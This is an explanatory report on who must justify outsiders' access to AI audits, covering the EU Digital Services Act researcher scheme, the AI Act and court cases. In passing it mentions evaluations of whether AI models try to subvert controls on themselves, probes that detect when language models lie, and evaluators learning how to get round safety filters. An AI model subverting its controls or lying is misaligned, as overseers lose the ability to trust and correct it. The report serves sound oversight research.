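# Who must justify outside access to AI audits and safety reviews, and whom the burden keeps out

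## What outsiders ask for and who has to prove what

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system that looks for risks or checks the system against a stated requirement, such as equal treatment of loan applicants. A safety review is the wider process in which a company or public authority decides, often using an audit, whether a system is safe enough to use. Developers do much of this work themselves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) reports that, at the start of 2024, developers examined their proprietary and unreleased systems mostly in-house and chose which methods and results to publish.

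An outsider is anyone other than the company under review or the body responsible for reviewing it, such as an academic, a journalist, a campaign group, a defendant or a rival firm. Outsiders depend on what the developer or the authority lets them see. A challenger is an outsider who wants access in order to check, contest or criticise a safety claim or a decision. The regulated party is the company that a rule or an official decision directly binds. Before a challenger gets access, someone usually has to prove that the challenger should or should not have it. This duty is called the burden of justification, and whoever has it loses if the proof falls short.

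### Reading, testing and contesting

People who argue about "access to audits" often mean different things. Some want to read a review that already exists, some want to examine the system themselves, and others want a say in an official decision based on a review. A person can get any one of these without the other two.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits, uses a machine learning model to pick out claims for fraud checks. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the department's 11-page analysis of bias in the model under freedom of information rules. The department had found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but had concluded that it had no immediate concerns of unfair treatment, as Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported. In *DWP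 accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, the Public Law Project complained that the department had turned down many earlier requests. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch alleges in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The department has since published a *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis of the Universal Credit Advances machine learning model* for the year to March 2025. Readers of either document can see the department's own measurements and its opinion of how much they matter, but they cannot rerun the test.

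Apollo Research, an organisation that examines AI models for covert misbehaviour, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They would test whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. A sceptic could not settle that question by reading OpenAI's own review, because the sceptic doubts OpenAI's word.

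Taking part in a test is also not the same as controlling it. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents by an international network of government safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record that Kenya ran a model itself. The paper also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that authority over test design brought at most partial independence when someone else controlled the computers, funding or model access.

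The burden is different for outsiders who want to contest a decision. In August 2026 staff of the California Public Utilities Commission approved an updated passenger safety plan from Waymo, the driverless taxi company, which wanted to carry paying riders in more of the state. Anyone may protest such a filing within 20 days, but staff explained in the Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that a protest must rest on one of six grounds, such as a breach of law or a material error in the filing. A policy objection does not count if the company has followed existing rules.

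San Diego's public transit operator and its taxicab committee each filed a protest, fearing harm to the taxi trade. The operator also warned that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks. The staff decided that neither had stated proper grounds, because road safety was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles, and taxi competition and local control belonged in a separate rulemaking. They applied no comparable test to the 29 letters of support, which mostly praised the expansion in general terms. They later asked Waymo for more detail on protecting riders during operational disruptions, a subject close to the transit operator's complaint, but did not connect the two. If the protesters had gone to court, they would also have needed standing, the legal right to bring a particular case, whatever its merits.

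### The parts of a burden

Prakken and Sartor's *A logical analysis of burdens of proof* distinguishes three legal burdens. The burden of production is the duty to bring evidence forward. The burden of persuasion determines who loses an issue if the evidence is balanced. The tactical burden is the pressure on a party to offer more because it would otherwise lose as things stand.

A request for access to an AI system raises the same questions in a practical form: who has to make the first move, what that person must show, who judges whether they have shown it, and who loses when the judge cannot decide. The things to be shown are usually identity, a legitimate purpose, independence from the company (and sometimes from its competitors), the means to keep sensitive material secure, and a need that a lesser form of access would not meet. The judge may be a regulator, a court, or the company itself.

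In American courts, plaintiffs by default lose if they fail to prove their claims. The Supreme Court began from this rule in *Schaffer v. Weast*, a 2005 case about parents who challenged a school's special education programme, as quoted in JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling* (2005). The rule has exceptions, and one old principle is that fairness does not ordinarily require a litigant to prove facts that only the opponent knows. Disputes over AI reviews don't fit neatly under either principle, because the outsider makes the request but the company holds the relevant information.

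The rule for ties matters more here than in most lawsuits, where perfectly balanced evidence is rare. Suppose a researcher asks for test logs and the developer replies that they contain trade secrets. Only the developer has read the logs. If it describes them vaguely, the judge has almost no evidence either way, which amounts to a tie. If the researcher carries the burden, the request fails, though nobody has examined whether the logs contain trade secrets.

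### Three arrangements

Most of the rules, contracts and court doctrines that govern these requests provide one of three kinds of access. Under access as of right, anyone may ask without giving a reason. Under qualified access, people must first prove that they meet set conditions. Under access by invitation, the company chooses whom to let in and agrees the terms with them.

| | Access as of right | Qualified access | Access by invitation |
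|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | Anyone | An applicant | The company, or an outsider who hopes to persuade it |
| What someone must show | The holder: a valid ground for refusal | The applicant: that the set conditions hold | The outsider: whatever the company wants to know |
| Who judges | The holder first, then usually a regulator or court | Usually a public authority or a court | The company |
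| Who loses a tie | The holder | The applicant | The outsider |

Freedom of information law is the standard example of access as of right, and the welfare case illustrates it fairly. On paper, the holder of the information must justify a refusal, but it also makes the first decision, and a requester who is refused has to spend time challenging that decision. These laws mainly bind public bodies, and nobody can use them to request information from a private AI laboratory.

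Supporters of qualified access tend to see it as a way past company resistance. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes a plan by Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic accountability, for an oversight board to certify outside auditors and a regulator to then arrange their access to company data. The European Union has since written a version of this into the Digital Services Act, under which a national authority approves "vetted researchers" who want non-public data from large platforms.

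Outsiders usually get access to the most capable AI systems by invitation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that third-party access remains at the developer's discretion and is often limited to sending queries. For the assessments it announced in November 2026, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the outside team and chooses which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

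A company can invite outside assessors in and then disagree with them about access without issuing a formal refusal that anyone could review. Within weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was limiting the work to part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the company's initial offer, that the assessors had access to its largest training run to date, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI turned down, as Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) noted, so outsiders have little to go on to judge who is right.

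### What an auditor can see

A company that says it gives access may be giving very little. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and study its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), and retrain the model. Grey-box access falls between the two. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers material around the model, such as source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's internal test results. Logs of what the system did in use also belong in this category.

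Critics of query-only audits argue that the results are misleading. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors must guess which ones matter. They also cannot tell the model's behavior apart from the effects of the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat the length of an evaluation as a dimension of access, along with the model and information about it. They note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote their scheme partly because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

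### What a refusal costs

When a company keeps a model's internals closed, an auditor loses more on some questions than on others. Goyal, Cen and Ho measured this loss in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026). They trained a small neural network, a "probe", to act as the auditor, and varied how far into the model it could see, from the output alone to successively deeper layers; how many queries it could make; and its size, a stand-in for computing power. Scoring the combinations showed when more of one resource made up for less of another.

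In one task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The models were 1,650 small classifiers built for the purpose. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the models' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense, because the gap is calculated from the models' outputs.

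Another task tested whether a probe could detect cheating by the developer. The auditor sends a query, and the developer secretly reports the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the prediction without looking odd. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how well it ranked manipulated responses above honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the final prediction stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it made and however large it was. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05.

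The third task was to detect when four large language models were lying. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the detector's score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data nearly made up for lacking access to the nearest layer. A detector trained on 3,000 transcripts without it scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 for one trained on 100 transcripts with it and 0.98 for one trained on 3,000 with it. But on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and in some cases more access made the detector worse.

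The classifiers were tiny, the probes were trained on labelled examples that a working auditor would seldom have, and the contour charts show the best of 64 runs. Even so, the results weaken the case for queries as a fair compromise. Enough queries can serve an auditor checking for bias, but not one who suspects that the company is doctoring its answers. A company has most reason to refuse the second kind of auditor.

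### Why there is a burden at all

Companies have reasons to limit outside access. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One safeguard under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can retrain a model and study its safety filters learns how to get round them, knowledge that would help an attacker if it leaked. An audit may also need personal data, such as applicants' records in an audit of lending decisions. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* lists privacy, secrecy and commercial interest among the reasons organisations hesitate to open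 such data. Company staff also have to set up and supervise the access, and those who know how may not have time.

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, considered security and privacy risks reason enough to vet researchers before giving them access to certain parts of a system (*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties*, 2024). Charnock and colleagues, however, consider leaks unlikely and think that safeguards borrowed from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, would probably contain the security risk. Because these safeguards take up staff time, they suggest that companies follow common standards, which would shorten negotiations over terms, and appoint a dedicated liaison to coordinate the evaluation. If they are right, these concerns justify placing conditions on access more often than refusing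 it.

The main objection to putting the burden on outsiders is that the party with the most to hide may control the proof. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe this problem in American and Canadian litigation. The company argues that the challenger has not shown why access is necessary, but the challenger cannot show this without the material the company holds. The company also claims that the material is a trade secret, and the request stalls. They call this the "privatization of proof". Their examples come from disputes that reached a court, where a judge can at least order disclosure, which is not an option for a challenger who depends on an invitation.

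A person with knowledge of the laboratories' past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

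## The EU's vetted researcher scheme for platform data

For the largest online platforms, the European Union has moved part of the decision about what outsiders may see from the companies to public authorities. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, places extra duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services individually and had designated 28 by the end of August 2026, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. They include TikTok, Facebook and Google's search engine. Article 40 of the Act requires them to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children.

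### What outsiders can see

Anyone can read part of a platform's safety review. Article 37 requires each designated service to pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year. Article 42 requires it to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, together with its own assessment of systemic risks and the steps it took to address them. Before publishing, the company may remove confidential information and anything that could weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. It must send the complete reports to the Commission and its national regulator with reasons for the cuts, but it does not have to give those reasons to the public.

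Even a complete audit report may leave much unanswered. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*, cites an analysis that found TikTok's auditors could not verify whether the company had changed its systems during the audit period.

Researchers who want the underlying data have two routes. Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly visible on the service, such as public posts, and researchers apply to the platform for it. Article 40(4), the basis of the vetted researcher scheme, also covers data that is not public. Researchers using this route apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, which orders the platform to provide the data if it approves the application.

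Much of the data covered by Article 40(4) comes from AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples such as the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations, the history of what it showed each user, the results of tests on new features, and data on automated content moderation, including records of changes to the system. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is mostly outside-the-box access. The examples do not include running one's own queries on a recommender model or examining its weights. They are only examples, however, and *Article 40 DSA*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, states that applicants may request any type of data if they meet the conditions.

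The scheme also covers AI features inside a designated service. In October 2025 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch asked for Google's data on AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, because it feared they would cut traffic to other websites and threaten media pluralism.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive the designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI counts 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold.

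Those searchers are only part of ChatGPT's user base, and a conversation that never searches the web may fall outside the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Even if the Commission disagrees, they expect the law to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. Researchers would then be able to seek access to OpenAI's data without an invitation from the company. They cannot do this for a chatbot that the Commission has not designated, because the EU's AI Act contains no similar right.

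### What a researcher has to prove

Researchers apply through an online portal that the Commission opened in late October 2025. They may file with the regulator in their institution's country or with the one in the country where the platform has its main EU office. Only the regulator in the platform's country can decide, and the other one gives it an initial assessment. Ireland usually decides, because its regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated when it published its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). It encourages researchers in other EU countries to file at home first.

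Applicants must justify their access by meeting the seven conditions in Article 40(8), which apply to every member of a team. Each member must belong to a research organisation and prove it, for example with an employment contract. Research organisations include universities and, according to the Irish regulator, may include civil society groups that do scientific research to support a public-interest mission. Journalists and independent researchers can apply but will fail without such an affiliation.

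Applicants must also be independent of commercial interests. The delegated regulation mentions a declaration as one way to show this. The Irish regulator requires applicants to demonstrate that they have no commercial interests, so disclosing one isn't enough. Applicants must also disclose who funds the project, how much they give and for how long.

The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the platform's measures against them. Users cannot use the scheme to get data for fighting a decision about their own account. Applicants must also show that the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate. If the same data exist elsewhere, they must explain why that source will not do, perhaps because it is unreliable or comes in an unusable format. The Irish regulator's page *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells researchers to check first whether public data would meet their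 needs.

It is hard to justify a request for data one has never seen, and Cen and colleagues found the same difficulty in litigation. To reduce the problem, the delegated regulation requires each platform to publish a catalogue of its data, and applicants may ask for items that the catalogue omits. The catalogues have not helped much so far. In a September 2026 lecture, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called them underdeveloped and highly superficial, according to notes by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

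The two remaining conditions are in tension, because applicants must prove that they can keep the data secure and confidential but must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. The regulator can require researchers to analyse sensitive data in a secure processing environment, a controlled system that often prevents them from copying the data out. Vetted researchers may not share the data with anyone outside the approved team, including peer reviewers, so other scholars cannot easily check a published finding.

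Approval covers one team, one project and one platform for a fixed period. Researchers must apply again to add a colleague, get more time, study a new question with the same data or compare two platforms.

### Personal data as a reason for vetting

The strictness makes more sense given what platforms know about people. The delegated regulation's examples of data include profile information, networks of relationships and records of what each person saw and how they reacted. In the Irish regulator's survey of 116 researchers, carried out between March and May 2025, 34% expected to request data that directly identify people, and 53% expected to request pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, pseudonymised data still count as personal data because someone with the right additional information could restore the identities.

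An academic used a personality quiz to collect Facebook data that ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The resulting scandal in 2018 gave platforms a reason to restrict researchers' access to data.

An applicant who wants personal data must name a legal basis under the GDPR and show that the team has assessed the risks, for example in a formal impact assessment. The regulator may consult the data protection authorities. The delegated regulation treats the platform's duty to provide the data as a legal obligation under the GDPR, which gives the platform a clear legal basis for sharing. This makes it harder for a company to argue that privacy law forbids it to comply.

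While the EU was working out these rules, platforms argued that researchers could not be trusted with such sensitive data. According to Bruns's notes, Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell data to paying customers. This is a good reason to doubt the platforms' motives, but there is still a case for vetting. Users have an interest in who sees their browsing history, whoever raises the point.

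### What a platform has to prove

The regulator has 80 working days, nearly four months, to decide on an application. It can take longer if it gives its reasons and sets a new date. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" specifying the data, the dates of access and the safeguards, and the burden of justification then passes to the platform.

Under Article 40(5), the platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and may do so only if it does not have access to the data or if providing them would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. Under Article 40(6), the platform must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

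When a platform objects on security or trade secret grounds, the regulator considers whether the platform has substantiated the danger, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the safeguards in the request already prevent it. A vague claim of trade secrecy should therefore fail. Commercial considerations can justify tighter safeguards but do not automatically justify a refusal.

A platform that disagrees with the decision can ask for mediation within five working days, but it must pay all the costs. The regulator may decline to take part, and the outcome does not bind it. If the two sides fail to agree, the regulator's decision stands. The delegated regulation also preserves the right to go to court at any time.

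It is less clear what a platform could argue there. The Irish regulator notes that neither the Act nor the delegated regulation expressly lets a platform appeal against a reasoned request or refuse to comply. Irish law, in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, requires the platform to provide access once the regulator has issued a request. But the Irish law firm Matheson advises that a platform may need to use the Broadcasting Act's appeal routes, within tight time limits, if it believes the researcher is not entitled to any data. Such an appeal would reopen the question of whether the researcher qualifies, which neither of the two grounds in Article 40(5) covers.

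A rejected researcher gets written reasons and may apply again, which starts another period of 80 working days. The delegated regulation gives rejected researchers no right of appeal, so a legal challenge would depend on the law of the country whose regulator refused the application.

| | Researcher who makes a request | Platform that contests it |
|---|---|---|
| What to prove | All seven conditions, for every team member | One of two grounds, with an alternative proposal |
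| Time limit | None for applying; the regulator has 80 working days to decide | 15 days to object; the regulator has 15 days to decide |
| Who judges | The regulator in the platform's country | The same regulator |
| If the proof falls short | No data | The request stands |
| What remains | A new application, or a challenge under national law | Mediation at its own expense, or court |

Once the regulator has approved a request, the platform has a harder case to make than the researcher, but delay still hurts the researcher more. If the regulator used its full 80 days and the platform used every step through mediation, the researcher could wait almost eight months for any data, even without an extension or a lawsuit. That is too slow for anyone who wants to study an election campaign as it happens.

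### A rejected application

Nobody seriously doubted that the applicants in one of the first refusals were researchers. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi belonged to a team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities. Two of the team had taken part in a European Research Council pilot exercise on Article 40. *If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes how they applied for TikTok data and where they went wrong.

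The team wanted to study how paid political content spreads. In Romania's 2024 presidential election, hidden influencer marketing and live streams on TikTok seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost, and the Commission had opened an investigation into TikTok over election risks. The team asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably supply. They also asked for data on reshares outside the platform, content that users had reported, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

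They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Coimisiún na Meán, which had the final say because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, refused on 19 February 2026. The application had failed on five of the seven conditions:

- The team had not proved its status as researchers.
- It had not said enough about its independence from commercial interests.
- It had not sufficiently shown that it could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
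- It had not adequately justified the data and the time frames.
- It had not explained clearly enough which results it would publish, given the data protection concerns.

By elimination, the regulator must have accepted the team's funding disclosure and its purpose of studying a systemic risk. Proof of researcher status should have been the easiest condition, since the applicants worked full-time at universities, but they failed it because they sent documents that were not in an official language of the deciding authority. The Irish regulator reads documents only in English or Irish, even when the application comes through another country's regulator.

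Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They had prepared the application like one for a research grant, which academics mostly discuss with other academics. They now regard it as a legal procedure whose outcome someone could challenge in court, and they recommend that universities treat it as an institutional application, involving data protection officers, security staff and lawyers from the start. When several universities take part, they may also need contracts that settle who is liable if data leak.

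They also think they applied too early. The regulators had not yet issued much of their guidance. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the Irish regulator's guidance on 20 February, the day after the refusal. In their view, a poorly prepared application wastes a place in a long queue at an authority with limited staff.

Goanta and Iamnitchi admit mistakes but also defend the high burden. Researchers who use Article 40(4) are asking to study Europe's "deepest vulnerabilities in the digital space", they write, and as citizens they would be disappointed if access to such data came without strict safeguards. This is a good argument for requiring secure storage and a precise account of the data, but it does little to justify a refusal over the language of an employment document. Such a refusal comes close to wrongful exclusion, although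 this team would have failed on the other four points anyway. A regulator could fix such a mistake with one email. By September 2026, according to Bruns's notes, regulators were going through several rounds with applicants before considering approval, which should catch such errors but also takes time.

Their account covers a single case from the applicants' side. Other researchers can't easily compare it with similar cases, because the data portal publishes an overview of each approved request but no details of refusals.

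### Few applications and no approvals

Before the scheme opened, 103 of the 116 researchers in the Irish survey planned to apply within the first year. They expected to file 602 applications in total, 448 of them in the first six months. By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is about a ninth of what this one group had expected to file in six months.

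The survey spread through research networks and personal contacts, so it probably reached the most interested people, and it is easy to say that one plans to apply. Coimisiún na Meán called the figures indicative. Even so, the gap is too large for optimism alone to explain.

The survey answers about obstacles suggest some reasons. Asked what might affect their ability to apply, 58% of respondents named secure funding, 47% the application process and 45% the compliance requirements. Only 16% had full funding in place, and 39% had access to a secure processing environment. In addition, 43% worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from research on large platforms. But the survey took place before anyone could apply, so it cannot show which of these obstacles stopped the people who never applied.

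No approval is publicly known yet. In May, the Commission described the 49 applications as under assessment, but the Irish regulator had already refused at least one, so the total may leave out some closed cases. An official told Brandstätter (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026) that no researcher had yet obtained access but the process was improving. In a lecture on 16 September 2026, Weller still put the number of approvals at zero. Twelve days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, but if Weller was right, the group had only a pending request. There is no public total for refusals.

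No request was approved in the scheme's first ten and a half months, so no platform had to justify an objection under the rules that put that burden on platforms.

### Public data and the fine on X

Article 40(12), the route to public data, has applied since 2023 and has produced more evidence about how platforms behave. Its conditions are lighter. Researchers don't have to belong to a research organisation, but they must be commercially independent, disclose their funding, protect the data, show that they need it for research on systemic risks, and use it only for that research. The platform decides whether they qualify, even though they may criticise it.

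*Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* lists inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data quality among the problems in the first year. Of the 27 researchers in the Irish survey who had applied to platforms' own access programmes, two received everything they asked for, 16 received part of it and nine received nothing. Bruns's blog, Snurblog, reported that TikTok had approved about three quarters of its applications, while X had rejected about three quarters.

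*How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' access requests. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act. Stravato Emes attributes €40 million of the fine to failures on researcher access.

The Commission's reasoning became public in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee, who regard the Act as censorship, released the decision. X had refused researchers who could not prove beyond doubt that they would use the data only to study systemic risks. The Commission rejected this standard, comparing it to demanding proof that flour, butter and eggs can make only one kind of cake, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digital Services Act* (2026). It also treated a wait of more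 than two months as undue delay and ruled out conditions about cost, institutional affiliation or location in the EU. Researchers who meet the criteria may collect public data automatically without asking the platform first.

The two-month limit applies to companies that handle public data. Regulators allow themselves nearly twice as long for the more sensitive requests under Article 40(4).

*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) points out that the access in dispute was equivalent to a service X sold to anyone for $5,000 a month. X therefore could not rely on privacy as a platform might when a researcher asks for private browsing histories. The Commission gave X until early March 2026 to change its system. In May it cited the fine, and commitments it had accepted from the online marketplace AliExpress, as evidence that it enforces the duty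 to share public data. It has promised to monitor vetted access as well.

### The Berlin cases

Researchers have also tried to enforce Article 40(12) themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that studies online debate around elections, sued X in Berlin in 2024 after the company refused it data for a project on German elections. The regional court rejected X's objection that it could not hear the case, but dismissed the claim because the group had lost time dealing with X and waited too long. Applicants for an urgent order in Germany usually have to act within a month or two of learning of the problem.

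For its next project, on elections in Hungary, the group set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as the company refused. A different judge at the same court decided that German courts had no jurisdiction, so the group would have had to sue in Ireland, where X has its European base. The group appealed, and on 17 February 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Berlin ruled in its favour. The court treated X's refusal to provide data as a civil wrong, for which the group could sue in Germany, and ordered X to provide access to its public data without quotas until 30 June 2026.

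The court rejected X's arguments that only individuals could be researchers and that the group was in any case an activist organisation with political aims. It also held that researchers have a right to the data and can enforce it in court without waiting for the Commission to act. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, who write from the winning side, acknowledge that the ruling does not strictly bind other German courts. The access the court ordered has since expired, so the group would need a new agreement or a new claim for another project.

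The ruling is less useful to an applicant for non-public data. Democracy Reporting International could sue X in Berlin because X had made the decision. Under Article 40(4), a regulator decides, and for most platforms that regulator is Irish. Goanta and Iamnitchi learned that Irish law governed their application even though they had filed it in the Netherlands. A researcher would probably have to contest a refusal by the Irish regulator in Ireland, where, according to Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, lawsuits are too expensive and financially risky for most research projects.

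## The EU AI Act: who may complain, appeal and see the file

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI according to the risk it poses. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers, and general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build products. Under the Act, a provider is the company that puts a system or model on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses a system. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules for systems, and the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

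The EU has since changed the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. A marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows which parts now apply. The provisions on complaints, explanations and enforcement against model providers started on 2 August 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. Some rights for outsiders are therefore already law but have little to apply to.

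| Provision | Who may use it | What they must show | What they get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | Grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act | No guaranteed answer |
| Explanation (Article 86) | A person affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk system | Legal or similarly significant effects, and harm as they see it | An explanation from the deployer |
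| Documents (Article 77) | Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | That they need the documents for their mandate | The documents, without undue delay |
| Complaint about a model (Article 89) | Firms that build on AI models | A reasoned account of the facts and the breach | No guaranteed answer |
| Alert about a model (Article 90) | The Commission's scientific panel | Reason to suspect an EU-wide risk, or that the model meets the test for "systemic risk" | No guaranteed action |
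| Procedural rights (Article 94) | The model's provider | Nothing | Reasons, a hearing and information about remedies |
| Appeal against a certification body (Article 44) | The Act does not specify | The Act does not specify | An appeal procedure |

### Complaints and explanations

A complainant under Article 85 need not be a victim, so a campaign group or a rival firm qualifies. The Commission's 2021 draft contained no right to complain. The European Parliament's 2023 version added one, along with a right to sue an authority that failed to deal with a complaint or report on it within three months. The final Act kept only the right to complain.

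Authorities must take complaints into account and handle them under the procedures of EU product safety law, which do not entitle the complainant to a decision. National administrative law may add a duty to reply. Complainants are better off under the GDPR, where a data protection authority must tell them the outcome, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

The Digital Omnibus also put the AI Office in sole charge, with some exceptions, of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of those that belong to a very large platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT fits both descriptions. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the office may act on an Article 85 complaint about such a system but does not have to. A national authority that formally requests action must give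 "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion. The office must then tell the authority within four months whether it will use its powers, and explain any refusal.

It makes some sense to ask little of complainants and owe them no reply. People can then report problems they cannot prove, and an office that owed every complainant a reasoned reply might do little else. But a campaign group that makes as full a case as a national authority is still not entitled to a reply.

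Article 100 requires the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, to involve any complainants closely in the proceedings when it considers fining an institution over its use of AI. The rules for cases against companies contain no such duty.

Article 86 gives someone who has lost a loan or a job because of a high-risk system a right to an explanation from the deployer. The deployer must explain what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. To meet the harm requirement, the person need only believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation does not cover test results or audits, which the provider usually holds. Because the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk applies only from December 2027, a deployer can argue that it owes no explanation before then.

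Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for fully automated decisions. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court can then read the material itself and weigh the interests on both sides.

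### Public bodies that can demand documents

Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection authorities, have the strongest rights of any outsider. Under Article 77, they can obtain documents they need for their work if the Act requires companies or regulators to keep them. Each member state must publish a list of these bodies, so a charity that does similar work cannot use Article 77 unless its government has listed it.

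Until July 2026, these bodies could ask the company itself for documents. They must now ask the market surveillance authority, which has to get the documents from the company where necessary. The amendment also removed wording that had limited their access to the sensitive uses of high-risk AI, so they can now ask about more systems.

If the documents do not show whether a high-risk system has infringed someone's rights, the body can make a reasoned request for a technical test. The market surveillance authority must then organise one and closely involve the body. A campaign group cannot compel such a test, but it can try to persuade an equality body to request one. The group may never learn the result, because the body must keep what it obtains confidential.

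### Complaints and alerts about models

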